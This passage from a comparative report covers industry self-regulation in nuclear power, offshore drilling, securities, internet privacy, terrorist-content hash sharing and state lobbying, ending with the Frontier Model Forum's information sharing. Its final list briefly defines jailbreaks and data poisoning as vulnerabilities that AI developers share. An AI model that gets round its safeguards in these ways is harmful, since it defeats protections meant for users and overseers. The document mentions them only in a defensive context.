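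The grades also affected insurance premiums. Plant owners insure their property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company. Its staff could look at the grades at INPO's office, and it charged the plants with the best grades lower premiums. The law did not require owners to belong to INPO, but the insurer did unless they could prove that they had equivalent oversight. By 2011 no owner had tried to leave INPO.

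INPO has since added continuous monitoring between visits. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes a system that collects data on equipment, power output and incidents, so managers can compare one reactor with another or with the whole industry.

INPO keeps its grades from the public, which may make plant staff more candid with inspectors but prevents outsiders from checking its judgment against later accidents. One of the few available comparisons is for Arkansas Nuclear One, where a crane collapsed in 2013. The electrical workers' union, IBEW, reported that INPO gave the plant a 3 when the NRC also rated it among the worst in the country, and raised it to a 1 two years later.

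### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

INPO earned its reputation for toughness at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems, including employees asleep on the job. The company's answers did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and letters. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric proposed a restart plan, INPO convened a panel of industry executives, who condemned the plan as seriously flawed. Several of the company's top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

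INPO had known about the problems for more than two years before the NRC ordered the shutdown. Peer pressure had not been enough to change the plant's management while the plant could keep running and earning money. Once the plant needed permission to reopen, its owner could no longer ignore what the rest of the industry thought of it.

Nuclear power has become much safer since INPO's founding. The Oil Spill Commission reports that by 2010 plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and that the rate of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its 1980s level. INPO's share of the credit is hard to measure because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained decades of experience. Economists could compare chemical companies that had joined Responsible Care with those that had not, but they cannot do the same for INPO because every nuclear operator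 belongs to it.

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten away about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the highly pressurized water. INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant during the years it was leaking. In late 2001 the NRC had wanted the plant to shut down and check for such cracks, but it let the owner, FirstEnergy, wait until February. The company admitted in 2006 that employees had given the NRC false information about earlier inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million.

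Both inspections therefore failed, partly because both relied on what the company told them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants without enough skepticism. It also asks whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

### The American Petroleum Institute as author and lobbyist

On April 20, 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and millions of barrels of oil escaped. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement that failed to seal the well. The Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama set up a month later, blamed mistakes by all three companies and concluded that those mistakes cast doubt on the safety culture of the whole industry.

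The American Petroleum Institute wrote most of the industry's safety standards, which the U.S. Department of the Interior had long adopted as regulations. The institute was also the industry's main lobbyist, and in the commission's view, this had compromised its standard-setting. Industry officials told the commission that the standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already reach. Government rules based on those standards had the same weakness. When the well blew out, no federal rule required the pressure test that should have revealed the leak, and no meaningful rule covered testing the cement.

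In 1991 the government regulator, the Minerals Management Service, was considering rules on how offshore companies should manage safety, but it agreed to the institute's request to wait for an industry standard. The resulting 1993 document did not even cover drilling rigs, according to the commission's account, which is quoted in Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report*. The institute then resisted attempts to make safety management systems compulsory. Britain had required something similar after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, but the United States did not do so until the autumn of 2010.

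The institute rejected the commission's verdict on the day it appeared. *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011) quotes Erik Milito, the institute's director for drilling and production, as saying the commission was "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident". But the commission had also counted 79 accidents between 1996 and 2009 in which companies lost control of wells in the Gulf. From 2004 to 2009, workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. This suggests that the gap came more from each region's rules and habits than from the dangers of drilling.

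### The institute the commission wanted and the one the industry built

The commission recommended a new safety body modeled mainly on INPO and backed by the industry's chief executives. The body would inspect companies and compare their records at annual meetings, and companies would report their scores to their boards and insurers. It had to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute. After five years an outside party would evaluate it, and if it had improved safety, the government could make membership compulsory. The commission also wanted operators with new leases to join or accept audits, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations from Key Reports* (2023). It insisted that these measures could not replace government oversight, and it asked Congress for an independent safety agency.

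The commission expected difficulties. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while drilling rigs move between very different wells. Oil companies range from global corporations to small independents, compete for leases and guard their technology. They also feared that agreeing on safety rules would expose them to antitrust suits.

The oil industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 within the American Petroleum Institute. The center accredits outside auditors, certifies companies' safety management and publishes lessons from accidents. In 2016 the National Academies called it a strong step forward but said it could not be independent of the institute's lobbying while it belonged to the institute. They recommended separating the two and requiring every company that works offshore to join. The center's director responded, "we'd love for everybody to be a member",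 according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016).

Many companies still had not joined by 2024. Members accounted for 78 percent of offshore activity that year, but several large drilling contractors, including Transocean, were not members, according to the trade blog Bud's Offshore Energy. The blog credits the center with strengthening companies' safety management and spreading good practice, but shows that the center's statistics leave out a lot. From 2020 to 2024 the center recorded 3 deaths from offshore work, and the government recorded 12. Four of the deaths missing from the center's count came from one helicopter accident on a non-member's platform. The center has issued only 45 certificates, to 24 companies, since 2013, according to HWCG, a group of companies that prepares for oil spills.

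The institute's standard has improved. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the disaster, accepted the latest edition as a response to its recommendation, and CSB's *Board Action Report* (2025) says following it should prevent future incidents or at least limit the damage. A lobbying organization can therefore write a good standard, though this one took a disaster and years of outside pressure.

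It is unclear how much safer offshore work has become. According to the magazine Safety+Health, the National Academies concluded in 2023 that it was safer than in 2010 but found "little evidence" that companies were working together on safety culture. Government injury figures from before 2023 are hard to interpret because some companies included COVID-19 cases. Between 2023 and 2025, injuries serious enough to keep people from their normal work fell from 1.6 to 1.1 per million hours, according to BSEE's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026). Lesser injuries rose, so the total rate fell by only 8 percent.

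Such figures are also a poor measure of the risk of another blowout. BP reported in 2009 that its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999, but an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people during that period. Investigators found that managers had monitored slips and falls but neglected equipment that could explode.

The government has since undone part of its own reform. After the spill, the Interior Department split the Minerals Management Service so that the officials who policed safety no longer worked for the bureau that leased out the seabed. On July 10, 2026, it recombined leasing and safety in a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* argues that the companies' failures, not the old structure, caused the disaster, that the two bureaus duplicated each other's work,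 and that all the safety rules remain in force. Democrats and environmentalists say the merger reverses key reforms (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The commission had faulted both the companies and the regulator, so the department's first argument leaves out half of the commission's finding.

### Stockbrokers and their compulsory club

American law has let securities firms police one another since the 1930s. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, an industry-run body that writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Any firm that trades securities for the public must join, and FINRA has more than 3,000 members. Its $1.3 billion budget comes from industry fees and nearly equals the SEC's. Thomas (2026) describes the system and recommends it for AI developers in *AI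 Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry, and FINRA must submit every rule to the SEC. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. Larger ones need public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months. FINRA examines its members and can fine them, make them repay customers, suspend them or bar them permanently. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Because Congress set up this system, rival brokers can agree on common standards without breaking antitrust law, a risk the chemical and oil companies had to worry about.

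FINRA's fines can be large. In June 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty at the time, for misleading customers, for system failures that locked them out of their accounts, and for approving risky options trading for people who did not qualify. The $57 million fine included in that total equaled about 6 percent of Robinhood's revenue the year before. In March 2025 FINRA fined Robinhood another $26 million and ordered it to pay customers $3.75 million. The second case raises some doubt about how much the first changed the firm.

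FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was slow to see how its own members were setting prices. Dealers on the Nasdaq market quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists noticed that for many big stocks the dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, which kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more. Competition might have cut the gap to 12.5 cents, saving $125 for a customer who bought and then sold 1,000 shares. The SEC censured the association in 1996 for failing to police its members, and required more public representatives on its board.

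The best-known failure involved Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq. His firm belonged to FINRA, which examined its brokerage business but missed the fraud he ran while managing clients' money at the same firm. By the time he confessed in December 2008, he had reported about $65 billion in fictitious wealth to his clients. FINRA then created an office for whistleblowers. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, had also investigated Madoff and received detailed warnings, but it missed the fraud too, much as the NRC had missed the hole at Davis-Besse.

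Thomas reports that the SEC has repeatedly compared this system with the alternatives and found that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the danger of capture. The SEC has an interest in that conclusion, because without FINRA it would have to do the work itself.

The courts have begun to limit FINRA's power to expel. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a small Utah firm, for misusing customers' money. FINRA then accused the firm of ignoring the panel's orders and started a faster case to expel it. Alpine sued, arguing that a private body may not use government power in this way. In November 2024, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A broker must close as soon as FINRA expels it, so a later review would come too late. The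 ruling was preliminary and left FINRA's other powers alone. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. INPO faces less risk of such a challenge because no law requires utilities to join it and it cannot itself order a plant to close.

### Which differences mattered

| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 26 utilities in 2010 | Companies with 78% of offshore activity in 2024 | More than 3,000 firms |
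| Joining | Voluntary, but insurers expect it | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Shared liability | Large | None of comparable size | Small, through a fund for customers of failed brokers |
| Inspection | Its own teams | Outside auditors | Its own examiners |
| Sanctions | Grades shown to peers, higher premiums, a report to the NRC | Refusing a certificate | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
| Lobbying for the industry | Done by a separate body | Done by its parent | Done by separate bodies |
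| Public regulator | Can close a plant | Can stop drilling | Must approve rules and can overturn penalties |

Three cases are too few to isolate the effects of seven differences, but they rule out some simple explanations. A small membership is not essential, since FINRA punishes firms in an industry of thousands. Small size matters more where the law does not require firms to join, because shaming works best among people who know one another, and the chief executives of INPO's member companies could all fit in one room.

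Shared liability helps to explain why utilities accepted INPO, and the insurer tied premiums to INPO's grades. But sharing the consequences of an accident is not enough by itself to make an industry create a body that can punish its members. After Deepwater Horizon, the government halted deepwater drilling, including on rigs that had nothing to do with BP, and insurance premiums for deepwater rigs rose by up to 50 percent. The other oil companies suffered for BP's mistakes, yet they did not create such a body. Part of the reason may be that the halt ended within months, while a reactor owner carries its share of the risk for as long as it runs a plant.

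The main evidence for keeping safety work apart from lobbying is what oil industry officials told the commission about their own standards. It is good evidence, since they had little reason to invent it. But separation alone guarantees little. The tobacco companies kept their research council apart from their lobbyists and still used it to mislead the public.

The evidence for inspection and sanctions is better. In the chemical industry, outside audits where the only penalty was losing a certificate had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents. Managers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant resisted two years of inspections and gave way after the plant closed. Inspectors need to be able to threaten a penalty, and in the nuclear industry the strongest threats came from the regulator and the insurer.

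The evidence is strongest for the importance of a public regulator. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, writing about Responsible Care, similarly argue that a code's effect depends on the regulation beneath it. The commission's chapter compares nuclear power with another hazard in the same industry, the toxic coal ash that electric utilities produce. After political opposition blocked federal and state rules on ash, the utilities adopted a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash slurry. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear reactors that INPO inspected. The ash plan had neither a regulator like the NRC behind it nor inspectors like INPO's, though the utilities also had other reasons to take more care with reactors, since people fear radiation more than ash.

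## Internet platforms: privacy codes, shared databases, state bills and lawsuits

In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish an American website for breaking a privacy promise, but no general law required a site to make one. Internet companies offered voluntary codes as an alternative to such a law, then let most of the codes lapse once Congress lost interest. They later cooperated more successfully on a shared database of terrorist material. When states began to legislate, the companies and their associations supplied bills they found acceptable and sued to stop many of the bills they opposed.

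### A promise to post privacy policies

In 1998 the FTC surveyed commercial websites and found that 92 percent collected personal information but only 14 percent disclosed anything about what they did with it. That year Christine Varney, a former FTC commissioner, created the Online Privacy Alliance, a coalition of more than 60 companies and associations. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011), a critical history of privacy self-regulation, recounts that the alliance said the industry was committed to "a credible system of self-regulation". Its guidelines for privacy policies were about 530 words long, and its guidelines for enforcing them were about 1,270. The alliance cited the growing number of sites with privacy policies as a sign that self-regulation worked.

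Online sales had tripled in a year to about $9 billion, according to the FTC's *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999), and the commission decided to give the industry more time. It judged websites by four principles. A site should tell people what it collects (notice), let them refuse further uses of the information (choice), let them see and correct it (access), and protect it from misuse (security).

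In February and March 2000, FTC staff checked again, examining 335 sites chosen at random from a list of the busiest American ones, and 91 of the top 100. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) gives the results.

| | Random sample | Most popular sites |
|---|---|---|
| Collect personal information | 97% | 99% |
| Post at least one privacy disclosure | 88% | 100% |
| Meet the notice and choice standards | 41% | 60% |
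| Meet all four principles, at least in part | 20% | 42% |
| Display a privacy seal | 8% | 45% |

Most of these sites had no privacy seal, a badge that a site can show if it joins a program that monitors its practices, so nobody outside the company was checking them. The staff also read only what the sites promised and did not test what the sites did with the data.

The commission voted three to two to ask Congress for a law requiring all four principles. One dissent, in the FTC's *Fair Information Practices in the Electronic Marketplace*, objected that no survey result could be high enough to satisfy the majority. The industry had made progress, since far more sites had a privacy disclosure than two years earlier, but a site can use its disclosure simply to tell visitors that it will sell their data.

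### The advertising networks' code

Most people did not know that advertising networks existed. A network places ads on many unrelated websites and leaves a cookie, a small file, in each visitor's browser. It can then recognize the same browser on other sites and build a profile of the person's interests. In November 1999 DoubleClick and other leading networks formed the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), and after long discussions with federal officials they published a code in July 2000. Members promised:

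- to require the websites they worked with to disclose the tracking and tell visitors how to refuse it;
- to give people reasonable access to personal data in their profiles;
- not to profile people by name using sensitive medical or financial data, sexual behavior or Social Security numbers;
- to accept independent enforcement, or else audits with public results.

The FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) praised this code but still recommended a law behind it. NAI's members took in over 90 percent of the industry's revenue, but only a law could bind the remaining companies, newcomers and any member that quit. Under the FTC's proposal, a company could have met its legal duties by following an approved industry code. Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented because he thought it wrong to regulate a whole industry because of a tenth of it that the commissioners in the majority could not identify.

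### Why the law did not pass

At a hearing in May 2000, most members of the Senate Commerce Committee seemed interested in some kind of privacy law, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*. The next year President Bush's new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, withdrew the agency's support for one. Banks had just begun sending customers the notices that a 1999 law required, and Muris (2001), in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, called them "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". He thought that nobody knew what an internet privacy law would cost, and saw no reason to regulate data collected online more strictly than data collected in shops. He promised to spend 50 percent more on privacy enforcement and proposed a national list of people whom telemarketers could not call.

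Privacy groups answered that without a law, companies with fair practices would be at a disadvantage, according to Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked*. This was the free rider problem again, because a careless site would benefit from the public trust that other sites earned.

Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, went ahead with a bill. It would have required companies to get consent before collecting sensitive data, such as a person's race or income, and to let people refuse the collection of other data. Customers could have viewed and corrected their records, and sued over violations. The bill would also have preempted state rules on online privacy. The committee approved it 15 to 8 in May 2002, according to Datamation's *Controversial Online Privacy Bill Advances In Senate*.

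The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2002) predicted that the bill would do "great harm to the Internet and electronic commerce" and complained that it singled out the association's industry. Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, also opposed it (California Healthline, *Senate Commerce Committee Reports Online Privacy Bill; Future of Legislation in Question*). Some privacy consultants worried that an impostor might use the right of access to get someone else's records. By September the Senate was busy with spending bills, elections and homeland security, and an aide to Hollings doubted that the Senate would vote on the bill that year (Gaudin, 2002, *Online Privacy Bill Stalls In Senate*). The bill never became law.

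The industry wanted this outcome and worked for it, but Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires that the industry's efforts plausibly caused much of the outcome. A change of president, a skeptical FTC chairman and the aftermath of September 11 might have been enough to produce it on their own.

### What became of the codes

NAI was down to two members by 2002. Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that anyone had conducted the promised audits, and no audit information became public. NAI had hired TRUSTe, a privacy seal program that was also an NAI member for one year, to enforce the code. TRUSTe's public reports on complaints about NAI shrank and then stopped in 2006. The dot-com crash closed many internet companies, which may explain some of the lost members, but it doesn't explain the missing audits.

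The code's main remedy also worked badly. A person who refused tracking got an "opt-out cookie", which marked that browser as one the networks should not track. Anyone who deleted their cookies to protect their privacy deleted the opt-out as well. Networks could also track people with newer kinds of files that the code did not mention.

The Online Privacy Alliance did little after 2001. A group for companies that sold information about individuals closed that year, saying the 1999 banking law had made it unnecessary, though the law did not cover its members. Gellman and Dixon, who write for a privacy advocacy group, call these programs a "Potemkin Village" that companies put up to satisfy regulators. The timing supports them, since the Network Advertising Initiative revived around 2008, when the FTC turned back to online advertising. It then wrote stricter principles and asked the public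 for comments, which it had not done in 2000.

That revival lasted much longer. Later versions of the code required members to let people opt out of targeted ads and to get consent before using sensitive data for advertising. From 2020, the code also barred members from targeting anyone under 16 based on their behavior. By 2025 many states had privacy laws, and that March NAI (2025) replaced the code with a "framework" meant mainly to help members obey those laws. Its president said, "We didn't want to be a 51st state law", according to MediaPost's *NAI Scraps Privacy Code, Offers Framework Instead*. NAI shut down its opt-out tools that September, as Loeb & Loeb's *The NAI Sunsets Its Legacy Opt-Out Tools* (2025) reports, and instead offered a browser extension that sends a general opt-out signal.

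The NAI still reviews its members every year and completed more than 70 reviews in the first year of the framework (NAI, 2026). But people in some states have lost protection. The old code let people refuse ad targeting based on data that isn't linked to their names, and MediaPost points out that the laws of Tennessee, Iowa and Indiana do not appear to.

### Fingerprints of terrorist files

In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) to stop groups such as ISIS from using their services. It became an independent nonprofit after a gunman used Facebook to livestream his 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Copies spread faster than any one company could remove them, and a video deleted from one platform could reappear on another within minutes.

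GIFCT's main tool is a database of hashes. A hash is a string of numbers computed from a file that serves as its digital fingerprint. When a member finds a terrorist video, it adds the video's hash to the database with a label such as "recruitment and instruction". Other members compute hashes of their users' uploads and look for matches. Each company decides for itself what to do about a match. Members never exchange the video or any information about the person who posted it, and reconstructing a file from its hash is extremely hard.

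A basic hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. Platforms therefore also use hashes that stay nearly the same when someone crops or compresses a picture. These catch more copies but can occasionally match an unrelated picture. At the end of 2024, the database held about 2.3 million hashes for about 330,000 distinct images, 78,000 videos and 200 documents (GIFCT, 2025). It held between five and six hashes per item, presumably because many items circulate in several versions. The total had reached about 2.4 million in the next annual report (GIFCT, 2026).

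Small companies gain the most from this. A small company may have no Arabic speakers or terrorism specialists, but it can compare uploads with material that YouTube's or Facebook's reviewers have already examined. JustPaste.it, a small site for sharing text and pictures, joined with technical help from Facebook, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database*. Before joining, companies must meet conditions such as banning terrorist activity and publishing regular transparency reports. Four platforms wrote their first transparency report in 2024 while preparing to join.

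The large firms lose little by sharing, because hashes reveal no trade secrets and platforms rarely compete to host terrorist videos. Each member can also act sooner or do more than the others, whereas the carmakers' smog agreement allegedly required each company to wait for the rest.

### How accurate the database is

Nobody outside the companies can tell how accurate the database is. Members can mark whether they agree with a hash's label, but by the end of 2024 they had done so for only about 2 percent of hashes. Nearly all of those marks were agreements, which is mildly reassuring, but members choose which hashes to mark, so the sample is not random and is weak evidence about the rest.

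About three-quarters of the hashes labeled by type of behavior fall under "glorification of terrorist acts", which requires more judgment to apply than the label for imminent, credible threats, which covers only 2 percent. A hash identifies a file but not the reason for posting it, so a clip from an ISIS video produces the same match whether it was posted by a recruiter or by a human rights group collecting evidence. If a company has deleted the original file, as privacy law may require, it can no longer check whether the label was right.

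Critics have attacked the forum from opposite sides. Writers at Just Security thought the forum's first transparency report did too little to answer concerns about freedom of expression, at a time when governments were pressing platforms to remove material quickly. A United Nations human rights expert had warned that states were effectively deputizing private companies to police loosely defined "terrorist content". The Counter Extremism Project, which wants companies to remove more, was disturbed that members need not report a match or act on one. Letting members ignore a match does protect some lawful speech, because one company's mistake does not automatically spread to the others. But a small firm without experts has little basis for deciding that a match is wrong.

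GIFCT has responded to some criticism. It first limited the database to groups on a United Nations sanctions list, and later published broader criteria after consulting outsiders. Terrorism researchers at a university consortium reviewed the database in 2024 and recommended ways to make it more transparent and accurate. In its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT promised to adopt recommendations during 2025. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* credits GIFCT with human rights assessments and regular reports, but asks that such checks be continuous.

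The founders still hold most of the power. According to GIFCT's *Governance*, the board consists of Meta (Facebook's owner), Microsoft, YouTube and up to two members that the other companies elect each year, with Discord and Twitch elected for 2026. X, formerly Twitter, is no longer on the board but still takes part in the database. When announcing the election, GIFCT (2025) explained that a human rights assessment had recommended seats for companies other than the founders. An advisory committee, with a majority from civil society and a minority from governments, cannot overrule the board.

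By December 2025 the forum had more than 35 member companies. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that seven companies joined that year, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic, and that the forum activated its emergency procedure for violent attacks 14 times. It had done so seven times in 2024. The forum is a real case of expertise transfer, though it reports how many hashes members share but not how many wrongful removals follow.

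### How a bill travels

Trade associations spread legal text from state to state, as the tobacco companies did with their bills to block city smoking rules. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used a computer program to compare nearly a million state and federal bills with examples of model legislation. They found that over eight years legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from such models, and more than 2,100 had become law. Over 4,000 of the bills benefited industries, and many of the others came from conservative or liberal advocacy groups.

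One model bill came from an organization of car dealers' associations. It let dealers sell used cars with unrepaired safety defects as long as they disclosed the recall, and that disclosure could also protect them if an injured buyer sued. Lawmakers introduced versions of the bill in about a dozen states.

The count left out bills whose sponsors had reworded the model and bills copied from models the reporters didn't have. But a copied bill isn't necessarily a bad one, or one the sponsor would otherwise have opposed. A part-time legislator with almost no staff may have wanted a finished text, the kind of help Hall and Deardorff describe.

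### Virginia's privacy law and its copies

California passed a strict privacy law in 2018, and voters strengthened it in 2020. Virginia became the second state with a broad consumer privacy law in March 2021, less than two months after its legislative session opened. In November 2021, Reuters reported that Amazon had drafted the Virginia bill, after raising its political donations in the state tenfold over four years. The bill's structure resembled that of a Washington State bill that Microsoft had supported but that never passed.

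| | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | A dedicated agency and the attorney general, and people can sue over some data breaches | The attorney general only |
| Time to fix a violation before a penalty | Not guaranteed | Always 30 days |
| Sensitive data | People can limit its use | Companies need consent first |
| What counts as selling data | Exchanging it for money or anything else of value | Exchanging it for money |
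| Browser signals that refuse a sale | Companies must obey them | No requirement |
| Employees' data | Covered | Not covered |

Virginia's law is stricter on sensitive data, and both laws let people see, correct and delete what a company holds about them. Virginia's is weaker mainly in enforcement. A company risks little by waiting for the attorney general to complain, because it can then fix the problem within 30 days and pay nothing. The law's narrow definition of a sale also weakens it, because advertising companies often trade data for services instead of cash.

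Industry groups then recommended Virginia's version elsewhere. In 2022 the news site The Markup examined 31 states and found 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working there for Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft or two associations, TechNet and the State Privacy and Security Coalition. By the time NAI dropped its code in 2025, 19 states had broad privacy laws. The 18 laws outside California all followed Virginia's general structure, and none gave people a general right to sue. Some, including Colorado's and Connecticut's, added stronger terms such as a duty to obey browser signals.

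Companies have a legitimate interest in similar state laws, since a website serves every state at once. Adopting the version that an interested company reportedly wrote is harder to justify. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this looks like weak capture at most, because Virginians gained rights they lacked before and it is far from certain that their legislature would otherwise have passed California's law.

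### NetChoice goes to court

State legislators did not always take the industry's advice, and from 2021 the associations sued more often. NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, has been the most active, and it also lobbies on AI bills. Its best-known case challenged laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021 because Republican legislators believed platforms were silencing conservatives. Florida barred large platforms from banning political candidates, and Texas barred them from removing posts based on the viewpoint expressed. NetChoice sued with CCIA, which had opposed the Hollings bill nineteen years earlier.

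One appeals court blocked most of Florida's law and another upheld Texas's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed to set aside both decisions and send the cases back. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law in all its uses. When such a challenge is based on free speech, the court must weigh the law's unconstitutional uses against its constitutional ones. Neither appeals court had considered how the laws might apply to services such as private messages or online marketplaces.

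A majority of the justices also told the lower courts how to treat the main dispute. They said that when Facebook or YouTube chooses and ranks posts for a feed, it is engaging in expression that the First Amendment protects, much as a newspaper does when it chooses what to print. A state may not override those choices to produce what it considers a better balance of opinions. NetChoice did not win a final judgment, but it got the principle it most wanted, along with a warning that the kind of lawsuit it prefers would be harder to win.

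### Laws to protect children

NetChoice has used the same method against state laws on children's use of social media. Most of these laws require platforms to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor can open an account. The results in 2025 were mixed.

| State | Main requirement | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Age checks and parental consent | Struck down in March |
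| Ohio | Parental consent for children under 16 | Struck down in April |
| Tennessee | Age checks and parental consent | Judge refused to block it in June |
| Georgia | Age checks and parental consent for children under 16 | Blocked in June |
| Mississippi | Age checks and parental consent | Supreme Court let it take effect in August |
| California | Parental consent for personalized feeds | Appeals court allowed most of it in September |
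| Florida | No accounts under 14 on some platforms, parental consent at 14 and 15 | Appeals court let it take effect in November |
| Louisiana | Age checks and parental consent | Struck down in December |

NetChoice did better before trial judges than on appeal, but the decisions against it mostly concerned whether a state could enforce its law while the case continued. In the Mississippi case, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, but that NetChoice had not shown enough harm to justify blocking it at once. In the California case, the appeals court held that NetChoice could not argue on behalf of its members that their particular feeds were protected speech, because that depended on how each company's algorithm worked. The companies would have to bring those claims themselves.

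The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the pornography industry, lost a related challenge to a Texas law requiring age checks on sexual websites. The Supreme Court upheld the law in June 2025 by six votes to three. The decision doesn't settle NetChoice's cases, because minors have no constitutional right to see pornography but do have a right to see most of what appears on social media.

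The free-speech argument is serious, and civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation make it too. To find out who is a minor, a platform has to check everybody. Adults may have to hand over identity documents before they can read or write about politics, and some will stay away because they want to remain anonymous or fear that the documents will leak. A teenager with hostile parents may lose a source of help. The Supreme Court accepted part of this reasoning in 2011, when it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in another case that trade associations brought.

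Critics answer that the companies use free speech to protect a business model. Many of the features that worry legislators, such as endless scrolling and notifications at night, are ways to hold users' attention, and could be regulated without restricting any opinion. In 2021 a former Facebook employee released internal research in which staff found that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. When an association sues, a company can also promote its child-safety tools while the association attacks the law. And when a judge blocks a law before it takes effect, nobody learns whether it would have helped children.

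Both sides have a point, and which one is stronger depends on the law. An age check on all of social media restricts far more speech than a rule against midnight notifications. Litigation also differs from the industry's other forms of influence because both sides are heard. A legislator who accepts a lobbyist's draft may never hear the other side, but in court NetChoice has to state its arguments in public, the state can answer them, and a judge with no stake in the outcome decides.

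In 2025 Virginia amended its privacy law, the industry's preferred model, to limit children under 16 to one hour a day on each social media service unless a parent chooses otherwise. The limit was set to start in January 2026, and NetChoice sued in November 2025.

### An association that split

The Internet Association could not achieve this kind of unity. Google, Facebook, Amazon and others founded it in 2012 to represent the industry in Washington. By 2021 Congress was considering antitrust bills against the largest platforms. Some smaller members stood to gain from the bills, while the biggest members, which also paid the most, stood to lose a great deal. The association avoided taking a position on antitrust, the most important issue facing its industry. Microsoft and Uber left that autumn, and the association closed at the end of the year.

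The members no longer wanted the same laws, so this was not the free riding that Olson described. NetChoice's lawsuits require less agreement, since its members need only want a particular state law struck down.

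## AI developers' own standards bodies, 2023–2026

In July 2023, companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, formed a joint safety body called the Frontier Model Forum. It publishes guidance and passes warnings between its members, much as internet platforms share digital fingerprints of terrorist files. It has no legal power over its members. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a stronger body modeled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organization. They first wanted the government to oversee it, but by September they were planning to proceed without government oversight.

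### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its executive director described it to a House subcommittee as an "industry-supported non-profit" (Meserole 2026). It is a trade association because competing firms fund it for a common purpose, though its stated mission covers only safety and security. According to Thomas, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it in April 2026.

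Much of the Frontier Model Forum's public work is guidance on safety frameworks, documents in which a developer says which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and by April 2025 the Forum counted 12 major developers that had. The Forum published four technical reports that year, on testing for dangerous abilities, the thresholds at which a risk calls for action, safeguards, and assessments by outsiders. It also gives grants to outside researchers through an AI Safety Fund and announced new recipients in December 2025.

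The more unusual part of its work is private. All the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information of three kinds, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in what a model learns from);
- threats, meaning attempts to break into frontier models or manipulate them, and who might be behind them;
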